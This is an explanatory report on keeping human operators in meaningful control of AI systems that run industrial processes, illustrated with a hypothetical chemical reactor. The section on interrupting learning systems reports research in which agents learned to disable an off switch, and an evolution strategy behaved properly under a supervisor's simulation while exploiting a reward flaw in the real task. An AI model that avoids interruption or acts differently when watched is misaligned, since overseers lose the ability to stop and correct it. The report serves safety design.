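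People also check and correct less when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In the life-support simulation, students made 98 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91 per cent for the most complex, where checking meant intervening in the system and watching the result. Students who only had to press a confirmation button skipped these interventions most often. On the reactor, an operator can read a second thermometer in seconds, but working out the heat of reaction from coolant flow and temperature takes minutes, so operators will probably skip that calculation first.

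The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure accepted wrong advice no more often than experts who were not, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further from the truth. Workload is also a plausible cause, since people with several tasks have less attention for each. But all the students in Skitka's experiment had the same tasks, as did all the participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, so neither experiment isolates the effect of workload.

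In both simulations, correct readings that contradicted the wrong advice were always available. If an operator's display and the AI system rely on the same faulty thermometer, the operator has no such evidence and would probably catch wrong advice less often than these experiments suggest.

Operators who approve a wrong output can later misremember what they saw. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots describing their decisions tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. Investigators of an incident on the reactor should therefore rely more on the log of what the operator saw than on the operator's recollection.

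### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents, language-model systems that carry out tasks in many steps, now face a similar stream of approval requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that handling these requests wears down the abilities needed to do it well. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own reports. It contains no new experiment and gives no error rate for tired approvers.

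In one cited study, experienced programmers supervising coding agents took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Similarly, a reactor operator who sees only proposals that have passed the validator's automatic check may treat approval as a formality, even though the validator tests only for dangers that its designers anticipated.

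Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If they count every approval as a success, approvals from tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. A plant can avoid this by judging the AI system on what happened in the reactor afterwards instead of on whether the operator approved its output.

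Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is reasonable, but finding out whether people will adapt requires long-term measurements, which the paper does not provide.

### When operators reject good advice

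Operators can also trust an AI system too little. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, this error was more frequent than trusting it too much. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and the model was right. They gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one 17 times. If they had followed the model whenever one of the two was right and the other wrong, they would have gained 61 correct answers and lost 31 more, although some of those 31 errors might have harmed a patient.

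*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have gained little from the model partly because they distrusted it, but they may also have asked it poor questions and so never received its best advice.

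According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are a common reason why people ignore an automated aid. On the reactor, an operator who has seen many needless warnings may reject the AI system's correct proposal for more cooling, which would be more dangerous than approving it. If operators hardly use an AI system, the company may also drop the approval step altogether, as Swissgrid did.

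A measure that makes operators more sceptical usually increases correct and needless rejections together. Let Δc be the increase in the catch rate, Δf the increase in the share of safe proposals that operators reject, and p, as before, the share of dangerous proposals. If a missed dangerous proposal costs M and a needless rejection costs R, the measure pays for itself when

M / R > ((1 − p) / p) · (Δf / Δc)

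Suppose a new review procedure on the reactor raises the catch rate from 57 to 80 per cent and needless rejections from 1 to 3 per cent. With p at 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is 9,999 × 0.02 / 0.23, or about 870. The operator would reject about 2,100 more safe proposals a year and catch 2.4 more dangerous ones. If a needless rejection means five minutes of slightly lower yield, missing a proposal that might burst the vessel could easily be more than 870 times as bad. For a cooling system where the worst outcome is a warm server room, the same procedure might not be worthwhile.

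### Remedies at the moment of decision

Training and a second approver are the easiest measures for a plant to add, but neither is a complete answer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews on simulated flights. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals. This is a reason to doubt that a second approver at the reactor would catch even half of what the first one misses. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no clear effect on it. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

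Explanations can make operators more likely to approve wrong outputs. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it cites, explanations that contained errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also gave up correct answers more often when the model's citations looked convincing. According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's output easy to check. An operator cannot quickly verify the explanation "The raw material is less reactive". "The coolant is leaving the jacket 2 °C cooler than an hour ago" is a better explanation because the operator can read the same temperature from an independent sensor.

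Displayed confidence has a measured benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers inserted errors into its advice on three of them. One group saw the model's general accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how many more errors the physicians caught. The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three other language models, rather than relying only on the model's own confidence. A reactor operator could find a wrong green light as persuasive as a convincing citation.

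A plant can also ask the operator to choose a setpoint before the AI system's proposal appears. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. However, the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all decided first and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. The study had no group that saw the model's answer from the start, so it does not measure how much deciding first helped. Doing this 288 times a day would take too long for the reactor, but the gate could hide one proposal in twenty, about 14 a day, until the operator has entered a value. Large differences between the two values would also identify proposals that deserve a longer look.

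Forced checks need careful design. Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulation had already opened all the necessary readings, so requiring them to open a screen would not have stopped them. Requiring the operator to type in the coolant's outlet temperature and say whether it fits the proposal might help more, but this is inferred from how the students failed and has not been tested. Another option is a minimum waiting time. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier process-control experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the aid acted on its own after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed it. These participants spent more time checking than those who had to carry out the aid's recommendations themselves. The result is hard to interpret because the groups differed in time pressure and practice, and a veto system has the dangerous default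 discussed above, since it acts when the operator does not respond.

Inserting wrong proposals on purpose would break up the long runs of correct advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this and giving operators who miss the errors a break, a different task or retraining. They cite no figure for how much this improves detection, but the simulation studies support the idea, because students who had experienced a failure checked more carefully afterwards. The plant could also use the inserted errors to measure what share its operators catch. Two a week on the reactor would give about 100 a year. If the operators caught 90 of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 83 and 95 per cent. The inserted errors would have to resemble real ones, including cases in which the AI system wrongly proposes no change, and the gate would have to discard them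 even if the operator approved them. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to rate staff, operators may start rejecting anything that looks like a test.

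## Override and interruption of a running AI system

An operator can still intervene while a wrong setpoint is taking effect, whether they approved it or work without an approval gate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish such real-time interventions from systemic ones, such as retraining an AI system whose accuracy has drifted over weeks. To intervene in real time, the operator has to know exactly what each button in the control room stops and what it leaves running.

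### Four ways to intervene

| Action | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Override | one output, for a set time | the AI system, with its other outputs |
| Interruption | the AI system's control of the process | the process, under the fallback controller |
| Maintenance bypass | the same, but at a planned time | the process; the AI system may calculate without effect |
| Emergency stop | the machinery | the AI software, unless the stop also blocks it |

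An override should hold until the operator releases it or a displayed time runs out. Otherwise, if a reactor operator replaces a coolant setpoint of 126 °C with 120 °C at 14:02, the AI system may send 126 °C again at 14:05. If the AI system also controls the feed rate, it may raise the feed to recover the lost yield and cancel the effect of the extra cooling, so overriding one value may require freezing others. After two or three overrides in a row, interrupting the AI system is usually better than overriding it again.

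Engineers bypass the AI system when they replace a sensor or install a new model. They can wait for a calm period and brief the next shift, so the main danger is that somebody forgets that the AI system is bypassed or also disables the validator or the safety trip. CISA and its partners advise plants to add the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system to their existing safety procedures, and to negotiate contracts that let the plant, rather than the vendor, decide when to disable AI features.

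An emergency stop protects people from moving machinery, for example by cutting the power to a stirrer. It does not stop the AI software, which can keep sending commands to a partly stopped plant unless the emergency stop also blocks them. On the reactor, the emergency stop must leave the coolant pump running, because the reaction continues to give off heat after the motors stop.

### An interruption step by step

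An operator's command to interrupt an AI system must take precedence over anything the system sends. The 1994 crash of China Airlines Flight 140 shows the danger of unclear precedence. While landing at Nagoya, the crew accidentally activated the mode for aborting a landing. In that mode, pushing the control column did not disengage the autopilot, which kept trimming the nose up while the pilots pushed it down. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot so that it would no longer ignore the pilots' commands.

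Next, the AI system loses write access. The controller that receives the setpoints should enforce this by refusing them, because a frozen program cannot carry out an instruction to stop. The controller must also refuse setpoints that were sent before the interruption but arrive after it because of network delay. Other programs may depend on the AI system's outputs, so CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of these dependencies. Without one, an interruption could leave a feed-rate calculation, for example, using an old value.

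The fallback controller then takes over, and the display shows that it has. An operator who sees only a lit button doesn't know whether the valve is responding.

Finally, a latch blocks the AI system from returning. Without it, the AI system could resume control as soon as the temperature looked normal and cause the same rise again. On the reactor, re-entry might require that

- the temperature has stayed below 157 °C for 30 minutes,
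- someone has found and logged the cause,
- the AI system has run for two hours in advisory mode and all 24 proposals have passed the validator, and
- the operator has switched it back on by hand.

The advisory period is a weak test on its own, so finding the cause is the more important condition. An AI system that had started to make detectable errors in 5 per cent of its proposals would still have about a 29 per cent chance of producing 24 in a row without a detectable error (0.95^24).

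### Transfer without a jump

When one controller replaces another, the two will usually calculate different outputs, and the valve jumps. Suppose, for this calculation, that the AI system adjusts the reactor's coolant valve directly and has it 60 per cent open. Without its third term, the fallback controller's PID rule is

u = K · e + I

where e is the error in the coolant temperature and I the accumulated correction. The coolant is at 122 °C, the fallback setpoint is 117 °C and K is 4 percentage points per °C, so K · e is 20. If I starts at zero, the valve closes from 60 to 20 per cent at the moment of transfer and most of the cooling disappears. If the fallback controller has been running unconnected for an hour, adding 2 points a minute for an error it could not correct, I has reached 120 and the valve opens fully.

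To avoid both jumps, the controller sets

I = u_AI − K · e

at the moment of transfer, where u_AI is the AI system's last output. Here I becomes 60 − 20 = 40, and the valve stays at 60 per cent. Because the coolant is still 5 °C too warm, I then grows and the valve opens gradually. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the same equation for the change from manual to automatic control, and industrial controllers have it built in. According to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the company's controller back-calculates the integral term automatically, or adjusts a constant bias if the loop has no integral term.

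The value of u_AI should come from the valve rather than from the AI system, whose last calculation may never have taken effect. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes with simulations, uses a standby controller that runs all the time and recalculates I at every step from the output actually applied, so it can take over at any moment, even if the AI system has crashed.

Many plants also use setpoint tracking, in which the setpoint follows the measured value until the transfer so that the new controller starts with no error. In a question to McMillan, an engineer at a pharmaceutical company estimated that 99 per cent of the uses of "bumpless transfer" in its plants include setpoint tracking. On the reactor it would be a mistake, because if the AI system had let the coolant warm to 126 °C, the fallback controller would adopt 126 °C as its target and hold it. McMillan treats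 setpoint tracking as an option that depends on the process, and it should be off for a fallback controller with a cautious fixed setpoint.

In the reactor's normal arrangement, the AI system only chooses the setpoint and the PID controller already runs the valve, so the accumulated correction is right. However, a sudden change of setpoint from 122 to 117 °C still moves the valve by 20 points. A limit of 0.5 °C a minute would spread the change over ten minutes, which is sensible before maintenance but too slow when the operator interrupts because the reactor is overheating. The plant should then allow an immediate change towards more cooling and limit only changes towards less cooling. McMillan warns that a sudden large change can disturb other users of the same supply, so engineers have to check that one reactor's demand does not take coolant from neighbouring reactors.

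According to the course notes, the process should also be at or near a steady state, a condition that interruptions often violate. The formula prevents a jump in the valve, but a reactor that is already heating up keeps heating until the new controller corrects it.

### Where the process should end up

Holding the last value is the simplest end state. It works when that value was safe and the process changes slowly, for instance during a short network failure. If the operator interrupts because the last setpoint was dangerous, holding it prolongs the danger. The PID controller can still respond to changes in coolant temperature if the plant holds the coolant setpoint, but not if it holds the valve position.

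Returning to conventional control is usually the best choice for the reactor. This reduces yield somewhat, but the process stays under control and the operator gains time. But the fallback controller must suit present conditions. A fixed setpoint that engineers chose for last year's raw material may be wrong for this year's.

Shutting down seems the most cautious option, but it takes the process through temperatures and flows that it seldom encounters. Hot steel contracts unevenly, liquids can thicken and block pipes, and if the stirrer stops, the contents may separate into layers. Rapid cooling can also let unreacted material build up if the feed continues. The temperature rise if it later reacts without cooling is

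ΔT = (m · h) / (M · c)

where m is the mass of unreacted material, h the heat that each kilogram of it gives off, M the total mass in the vessel and c its heat capacity. With 100 kg of unreacted material at 1,500 kJ/kg, in 5,000 kg of contents with a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg · °C), the rise is 15 °C. A reactor that an operator restarts and brings back to 158 °C could therefore reach 173 °C, 2 °C below the trip. An AI system trained on normal running has also seen few restarts, so it should stay off until the reactor is steady again.

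Some processes cannot be shut down safely. If a data centre's cooling stops while the servers run, they overheat, so the safe state is to run more cooling than necessary. Engineers therefore have to choose the end state separately for each process and each reason for interrupting it. They have to do this in advance because an operator facing an alarm has no time to compare options. When the reactor reaches 175 °C, the safety trip shuts it down automatically, because the risk of the vessel bursting then outweighs the hazards of a shutdown.

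### The time budget

An interruption only helps if it takes effect before the trip. Suppose a wrong setpoint makes the reactor heat up by 2 °C a minute. The operator has 10 ÷ 2 = 5 minutes between the alarm at 165 °C and the trip at 175 °C. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 2 minutes to diagnose the problem and 0.5 minutes to act, and the temperature then keeps rising for 2 more minutes. That adds up to 5.5 minutes, so the interruption takes effect half a minute too late even though the operator made no mistake.

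| Alarm at | Temperature rise | Time to trip | Left over after 5.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 °C | 2 °C a minute | 5.0 minutes | −0.5 |
| 160 °C | 2 °C a minute | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 |
| 160 °C | 3 °C a minute | 5.0 minutes | −0.5 |
| 160 °C | 2 °C a minute at first, doubling every 10 °C | 4.7 minutes | −0.8 |

An alarm at 160 °C gives 7.5 minutes, two more than needed. This margin is unreliable, because even the earlier alarm comes too late if the rate of temperature rise doubles every 10 °C as the reaction speeds up (last row).

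Because the reactor normally runs close to 160 °C, ordinary fluctuations would set off the earlier alarm repeatedly. The plant could lower the AI system's limit to 156 °C and accept less yield. It could also add an alarm that sounds when the temperature has risen by 2 °C within a minute. If the rise starts from 158 °C, this alarm also leaves 7.5 minutes, and it does not sound when the reactor is steady at 159.5 °C.

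Interrupting first and diagnosing afterwards also saves time. Without the two minutes of diagnosis, the interruption takes effect after 3.5 minutes, which is soon enough in every row of the table. An operator can do this only if interrupting is harmless when the AI system is not the cause, which is a strong reason to build a good fallback controller and a smooth transfer. If a failed coolant pump is causing the rise, however, the interruption does not stop it, and the operator still has to find the cause before the trip.

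These times are assumptions, and measured takeover times can be quite different. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires the person to be aware enough of the situation, and an operator who has watched a quiet screen for hours may need much more than two minutes to understand it. CISA and its partners similarly advise caution with AI systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

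### Interrupting a system that goes on learning

Some AI systems continue to learn while they run the process, so they also learn from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, which gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

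A learning system rewarded for the reactor's yield would learn that high temperatures often lead to an interruption and a period of low yield. This might make it more cautious, but it would be learning how the operators behave as well as how the reactor does. If the night shift interrupted less often, the system could learn to run the reactor hotter at night.

Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm calculates the value of an action. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

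Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action actually taken next

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, the best action in the next state is worth 10, and the action that an interruption imposes is worth 4. Q-learning uses the value of the best action whether or not an interruption follows, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Sarsa's target is 10 without an interruption and 4.6 with one, or 7.3 on average if half the steps end in an interruption. If another action were worth 8 and never led to an interruption, Sarsa would come to rate it higher than the first action, while Q-learning would not.

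Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it behaves as if it will never be interrupted again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but becomes so if its update target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one. They left open whether all algorithms, including those that search directly for a good policy, can be modified as easily. They also left open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly maintenance bypass, where the AI system should prepare for the interruption instead of ignoring it.

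The proofs require the algorithm to keep trying every action in every state. Some interruptions must therefore fail to take effect, which a chemical plant could hardly accept, although their share shrinks towards zero. One schedule that satisfies the proof ignores a share c/log t of interruptions after t steps, with c between 0 and 1. If c = 1 and the reactor's AI system makes a proposal every five minutes, it would still ignore about 9 per cent of interruptions after a year. A smaller c reduces the share but never to zero. A plant would have to either make every interruption work and do without the guarantee, or let the system learn on a simulator, where ignoring an interruption is harmless.

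*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested whether a learning agent would avoid interruption in a small simulated grid. The agent had to cross a square where an interruption stopped it half the time, but it could take a detour to a button that disabled the interruptions. The A2C algorithm learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but to get this result the researchers had to make it learn from the action that took effect rather than the one it had chosen. A plant whose AI system learns from logs therefore has to record both the action the system chose and the action that took effect.

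Leike and colleagues presented the two algorithms as examples of a known division between algorithms that learn about the policy they are following and those that can learn about a different one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the result depends on the quantity the algorithm optimises and that this division does not predict it.

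| Algorithm | What it learns from | Learned to disable the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best next action | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | next action drawn from its own policy | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | next action actually taken | yes |
| Evolution strategy | total reward | yes |

In another test by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it act and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the simulation and to exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both and was stopped every time. They consider an agent like the Q-learning one arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward is wrong.

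But indifference has a drawback. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid a drink that made their later movements erratic, because they ignored every difference between the action they chose and the one actually carried out. These are toy problems with a few dozen squares at most, so the results are of little use for estimating how often a plant's AI system would learn to avoid interruption. But they show that the choice of algorithm matters and that a clean record in simulation is weak evidence.

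A plant can freeze the model during operation and retrain it later, but the data will still contain the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting them is also likely to introduce a bias. If engineers removed every hot run that an operator cut short, the remaining hot runs would be those that ended well, and the retrained model would underestimate the danger.

### Separation and testing

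The interruption path must work when the AI system has failed, so it should share as little as possible with it.

The network matters most for stopping an AI system when that system runs in the cloud. If the stop command travels over the same connection as the setpoints, a fault or an attacker can block the command while the old setpoints stay in effect. A switch wired to the local controller avoids this. For AI systems that only need to read data, CISA and its partners recommend sending the data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. An AI system that controls the process directly needs a connection into the network, and plant staff must be able to cut that connection on site.

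Shared sensors can make an interruption useless. If the AI system and the fallback controller share a coolant thermometer that reads 5 °C too low, the fallback controller will keep the coolant 5 °C too warm. The decision to interrupt, like an approval, therefore needs a measurement from a separate sensor. The software behind the interrupt button should run on a different computer from the AI system, with its own power supply, and an update to the AI system should not be able to change it. The AI system and the fallback controller unavoidably share some parts, such as the coolant valve. If that valve sticks, only the safety trip can help, because it has its own valves.

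A switch that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. If it fails on average once in ten years and engineers test it every τ years, it is out of order for a share of about

0.1 · τ / 2

of the time. That is 5 per cent with a yearly test and 0.4 per cent with a monthly one.

CISA and its partners recommend testing AI systems on separate equipment first, then on more realistic setups with real hardware, and only then in production. For any change to a control system, McMillan requires realistic simulations of the process, including abnormal conditions. To test the interruption path, the simulations should include a frozen AI program, a broken network connection and an AI system that keeps sending setpoints after the operator has pressed the button. Engineers can also simulate a temperature rise of 2 °C a minute and measure how long operators take to stop it after the alarm.

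A monthly test on the running reactor can begin in a steady state well below 160 °C. The operator presses the button, and engineers check whether the controller rejects the AI system's next setpoint, how far the valve moves, and whether the latch holds. If the plant then runs on the fallback controller for a whole shift, the operators also get practice working without the AI system.

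## Why operators intervene late or not at all

An interrupt button helps only if the operator presses it in time. When the AI system on the imaginary reactor has direct control, the operator has no proposals to approve and no valve to adjust, and on almost every day should do nothing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the AI system does not resist them. Decades earlier, psychologists had explained how this happens in conventional plants.

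### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operators. The evidence for some of her premises is better than for others.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require skills that operators develop by running the process.

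Bainbridge argued that manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has only watched a process for years may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator brings a process to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the temperature swing above and below the target. An operator who is out of practice makes a change, waits to see the result and then can't tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from the change itself. Bainbridge's claim is plausible, but she gave no numbers for it. The studies she cited compare beginners with experienced operators and don't measure how fast experienced operators lose their skill.

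Understanding a process also depends on practice. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom training cannot replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day still relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand. If the validator on the imaginary reactor stops nine in ten of the 10.5 dangerous proposals a year, each of five operators sharing the console would face a dangerous setpoint about once in five years.

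The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must make decisions with very little information.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

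Her main conclusion from these premises is that a person who has to take over needs more skill and less work than average, because something is usually wrong with the process by then. But automation tends to leave them with less skill and then suddenly give them a lot of work.

Bainbridge also objected to monitoring itself. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. In 1983 the computer at least followed written rules that an engineer could review afterwards, whereas a neural network that chooses coolant setpoints has no such rules.

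Automatic control can even hide a growing fault. Suppose deposits in the reactor's cooling jacket force the AI system to keep lowering the coolant setpoint. The coolant valve, normally 60 per cent open, then opens by another 2 percentage points every hour. The reactor stays at 158 °C for 20 hours, until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. An operator who watches only the reactor temperature sees nothing wrong until then. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements of this kind and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

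### Missed failures under steady automation

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested part of this argument in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

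After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine changed in reliability. People thus seem to check an aid less when its reliability is constant, even if it is not especially high. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

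This second result is only weak evidence against Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because an experiment needs enough malfunctions to measure a detection rate, whereas a dangerous proposal occurs about once every five weeks on the reactor. The result does suggest that other work draws attention away from monitoring. If a plant has one operator watch three reactors because the AI system has freed up time, it recreates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues' participants missed failures.

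*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation worked, but they knew less about what was happening and coped worse when it failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Advisory mode already does this, because the AI system selects the setpoint.

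Researchers disagree about how well this pattern predicts behaviour in a complex plant, because not all experiments show it. In the life-support simulation described earlier, for example, students did not accept more wrong diagnoses with the most automated of the three aids than with the other two.

Drivers of partly automated cars do much the same job as an operator under direct control. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people monitoring such a car for hazards detected fewer as time went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, so an operator who seems to be doing nothing may still find the job tiring. However, the meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on driving as mixed. Some but not all studies found markedly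 more glances away from the road, and several found about the same workload as in manual driving.

The time drivers need to take over also varies greatly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, so a designer who allowed for the average driver would leave the slowest ones far too little time. These times measure only how long drivers took to resume control, and a driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic. Similarly, a plant operator can press the interrupt button faster than they can work out what the reactor is doing.

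### A plant upset with and without AI support

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured such responses in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, they compared 23 participants who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had an AI system. The AI system diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, including exact values, and the participants carried them out. Most participants were master's students, many of them in chemical engineering.

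Each participant dealt with three upsets. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump power in the meantime. The third began with a temperature control failure and grew into a flood of alarms, during which they had to keep the reactor from overheating.

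| Upset | First action without AI | First action with AI | Final correction without AI | Final correction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 4.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Nitrogen supply | 4.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Temperature control | 3.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 13.1 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The AI group took its first action significantly earlier in the first two upsets and made its final correction significantly earlier in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant in the third upset, which was the hardest. Some people in the AI group were also much slower than the group's average. In the first upset, the group's mean time to first action was 107 seconds, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds.

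The time budget for the reactor was based on the operator acting 3.5 minutes after the alarm. Participants without AI support took longer than that on average in two of the three upsets. The comparison is rough because the faults were different and experienced operators might be faster, but 3.5 minutes does not look like a pessimistic assumption.

The AI group was faster but less aware of the situation. When asked during each upset what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to result, participants in the AI group scored significantly lower overall. After each upset, participants also rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. One possible reason is that people who have missed something do not know it. If so, asking operators whether they feel well informed will not show whether they are.

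Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI support reduced workload, but their data only partly support this. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants with AI were less frustrated and had a lower heart rate, though the heart rate difference was only borderline significant.

A second analysis of the experiments, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, gives the number of participants as 47, although its two groups add up to 48. Its abstract mentions increased awareness, but its results show lower awareness scores in the AI group. Eye-tracking showed that this group focused on the AI suggestions and looked less at the procedures. They also opened fewer detailed plant diagrams. Yet the outcomes for the plant, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both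 groups. The support helped least during the alarm flood, when participants most needed it. Those with AI became less accurate and reported a higher task load.

Participants who more often acknowledged the AI suggestions had higher awareness scores. They may have been more attentive in general, so the correlation cannot show whether following the AI system closely makes people more aware.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues observed 92 participants in four set-ups, from paper procedures to AI support (*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, 2024). Several did not notice an AI suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI system only when running out of time. When the AI system seemed to contradict the procedures, participants stopped using it. In the third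 process upset, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to ignore the other alarms.

In all these experiments the participants made every change to the plant themselves. When an AI system controls the plant directly, the operator does less and would probably know less about the state of the process. The Torino experiments did not test this, or whether people notice when an AI system goes wrong.

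### Two handovers that failed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, such as from vehicle to bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to avoid needless emergency braking, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. A warning reached the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

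The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely checked its in-car camera recordings.

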